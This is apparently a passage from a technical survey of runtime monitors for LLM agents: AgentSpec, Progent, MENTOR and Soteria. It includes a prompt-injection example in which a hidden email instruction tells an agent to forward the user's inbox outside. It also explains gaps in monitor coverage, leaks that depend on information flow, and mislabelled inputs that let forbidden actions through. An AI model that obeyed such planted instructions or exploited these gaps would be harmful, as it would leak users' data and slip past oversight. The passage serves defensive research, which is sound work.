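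The researchers wrote these rules from the risk descriptions in the test sets, so the results show that AgentSpec can express known risks, but not how well it handles unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules for the coding agent after receiving a tenth of the cases as examples, and its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some protected only the files named in the examples, and one of its rules for the robot banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant.

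The checks take little time. Evaluating a condition took 2.8 milliseconds on average for the coding agent, whose runs lasted 25 seconds. This doesn't include the time a user takes to answer or a language model takes to reconsider.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) focuses on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list says to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

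Progent's policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid tool calls based on the tool's name and arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Here the rules allow Slack messages to the user but no emails, so Progent blocks the forwarding and the agent finishes the summary. When Progent blocks a call, it can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

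A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Since an attacker might manipulate that model, a separate solver checks each update. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update needs approval, so between approvals the agent's permissions can only shrink, whatever the attacker writes. The permitted calls can still be harmful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's security depends heavily on whether the rules are correct and complete.

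On two test sets for prompt injection, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% (AgentDojo) and from 70.3% to 3.9% (ASB). The agent completed about as many of its proper tasks as before. These tests automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to represent a careless user, so the results don't rely on the guarantee that permissions only shrink. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Expansions made up 6% of updates.

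The agent in the main tests used GPT-4o. Agents with newer models can be harder to attack. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without any defense, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

Progent also illustrates how actions can bypass a monitor. Users can install it as a proxy between the agent and its external tools without changing the agent's code, but the proxy doesn't monitor calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those calls by adding Progent to the agent itself. Neither setup restricts the text that the agent writes to its user.

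A Progent rule tests one call at a time, so it can't express "no Send after FileRead". *CaMeLoT* (2026) likewise describes Progent's checks as local rather than over sequences. Progent could get the same effect by removing the permission to send once the agent has read a file. This update would take effect automatically because it only shrinks the set of allowed calls, but the language model would first have to propose it, which isn't guaranteed.

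### Rules that require an action

Refusing calls is enough for safety properties, but many workplace rules require the agent to do something. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built a shield that turns a written manual into formal rules. In their example, an agent books business travel under a manual that requires it to check the distance before booking and forbids flights under 500 kilometers. The second rule becomes

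G(distance_small(x, y) → G ¬booked_flight(x, y))

where x and y are the two cities and G means "from now on". Once the agent learns that the distance is short, it may never book a flight between those two cities. Flights on other routes remain possible.

MENTOR treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and an opponent chooses the tools' results. It blocks any call after which the agent might be unable to comply with the manual. When it allows a call but the agent still has duties to fulfill, it also suggests a useful next step.

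The agent ends its work by calling *done*, and MENTOR rejects this call until the booking has succeeded. Bauer and colleagues' *end* action served the same purpose, but their insertion automaton could perform the missing action itself, while MENTOR can only advise the agent to perform it. An agent that ignores the advice could continue forever, so MENTOR stops rejecting *done* after a preset number of calls.

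A second version of MENTOR acts while the model is writing, and it needs access to the probabilities of each next token. Adapting the method of *Follow the STARs*, it sets to zero the probability of tokens that can lead only to unsafe tool names and raises the probability of those that lead toward a useful call. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because arguments that are acceptable separately may be unsafe together.

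Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. On airline customer-service tasks, MENTOR raised this share from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, Haiku improved only from 23% to 26%. In one domain, the open model Gemma 4 succeeded on 51% of tasks without a guard, 47% with Progent, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. The comparison disadvantages Progent, which was designed to stop attacks and gives little guidance on procedures.

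MENTOR's game is exact, but its inputs may be wrong because language models translate the manual into rules and convert free-text results into labels such as "under 500 kilometers". If a model mislabels a 450-kilometer trip as longer than 500 kilometers, the shield's observation is wrong, as with the faulty gauge, and MENTOR lets the agent book a forbidden flight. Labeling cost at most 1.2 cents per task, and Anand and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible.

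*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a verified plan. Before the agent makes any calls, a program checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. During the run, the agent may depart from the plan, but a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. The agent can then consult the plan for another way forward.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models, and no run broke a rule. This follows from the design, because the monitor blocks violations of the same formulas that the test uses to count them. The result doesn't show that the formulas capture the written policies, and He and colleagues had to correct some formulas and add others while checking their results.

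With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. On harder tasks involving files and documents, the same model completed 18.6% with Soteria. Without a guard it completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without a violation. The monitor added negligible delay. Planning raised the cost of each airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, but the file tasks cost less than half as much as before.

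The following table compares what the four systems can do when an agent is about to break a rule.

| System | End the run | Block one call | Perform another action itself | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Yes | Yes, by having the model reconsider | Yes | Yes |
| Progent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| MENTOR | No | Yes | No | No |
| Soteria | Only if a tool returns an invalid result | Yes | No | No |

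One of Soteria's rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, to confirm the result. A monitor that only blocks calls can't make the agent do this. Soteria checks that every path through the plan includes the read, and checks again when the agent tries to finish. In AgentSpec's language, a rule could instead trigger when the agent finishes and perform the missing read.

Neither solution works if the agent's program crashes just after writing the file. As with insertion automata, the repair works only if the target keeps running until the monitor can act again.

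### Sending no private data outside

The policy "send no private data outside" can mean that no message to an outsider may contain private text. This is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it if it can recognize private text. The policy can also mean that nothing an outsider receives may depend on private data. This is an information-flow policy, so no monitor that observes only one execution can enforce it exactly.

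Suppose an agent reads a confidential email saying that a merger has fallen through, then writes to a caterer, "Please cancel the champagne." The message contains no text from the email, but the caterer may guess what happened.

In practice, a monitor has to enforce a simpler rule instead.

| Rule | Systems that can express it | Harmless action it may block | Leak it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send only to approved recipients | All four | Writing to a new supplier | Private data sent to an approved recipient |
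| Send nothing that contains listed private phrases | All four | Quoting a phrase that is already public | The champagne message |
| Send nothing outside after reading private data | AgentSpec, MENTOR, Soteria | Ordering lunch after reading the email | A way of reading or sending that the rule omits |
| Ask a person before sending anything outside | AgentSpec, Progent | A message the person wrongly refuses | A message the person wrongly approves |

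All four systems can express the first two rules because they can test a call's arguments. Progent's example with the hidden instruction uses a list of approved recipients, which works because the attacker's address isn't on it. But if the task requires an email to the caterer, a rule that allows any text to that address also allows sending the whole inbox there. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the permissions the task needs.

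Only the rule against sending after reading blocks the champagne message without a person's help. Like "no Send after FileRead", it also blocks unrelated messages, so it is impractical for an assistant that reads private email all day.

A more precise monitor would track where each piece of data came from. Soteria's rules can require that a refund amount come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, and its verifier records which tool results contributed to each variable in the plan. Forbidding a source is harder than requiring one, because anything a language model writes after reading a private email may depend on that email. If the monitor treats all later text as private, it again blocks every message after the first private read. If it tracks only copied values, it misses text that depends on the email without copying from it, as in the champagne example.

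Shi and colleagues describe two systems that control data flow more directly. FIDES attaches confidentiality labels to data and restricts where labeled data can go, but someone has to label the sources in advance. CaMeL works out the flow of control and data from the user's request, so that text from elsewhere can't redirect the program, but it requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that enforcing any rule that depends on an agent's history requires reliable records of where data came from.

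Asking a person for approval avoids the need for a formal definition of private data. In AgentSpec's tests, the coding agent tried to follow 14 of 30 instructions to post sensitive files online. The rule flagged all 14 programs, and the researchers, acting as the user, rejected every one. A monitor can guarantee that no message leaves without approval, but keeping private data inside then depends on the person who approves the messages.
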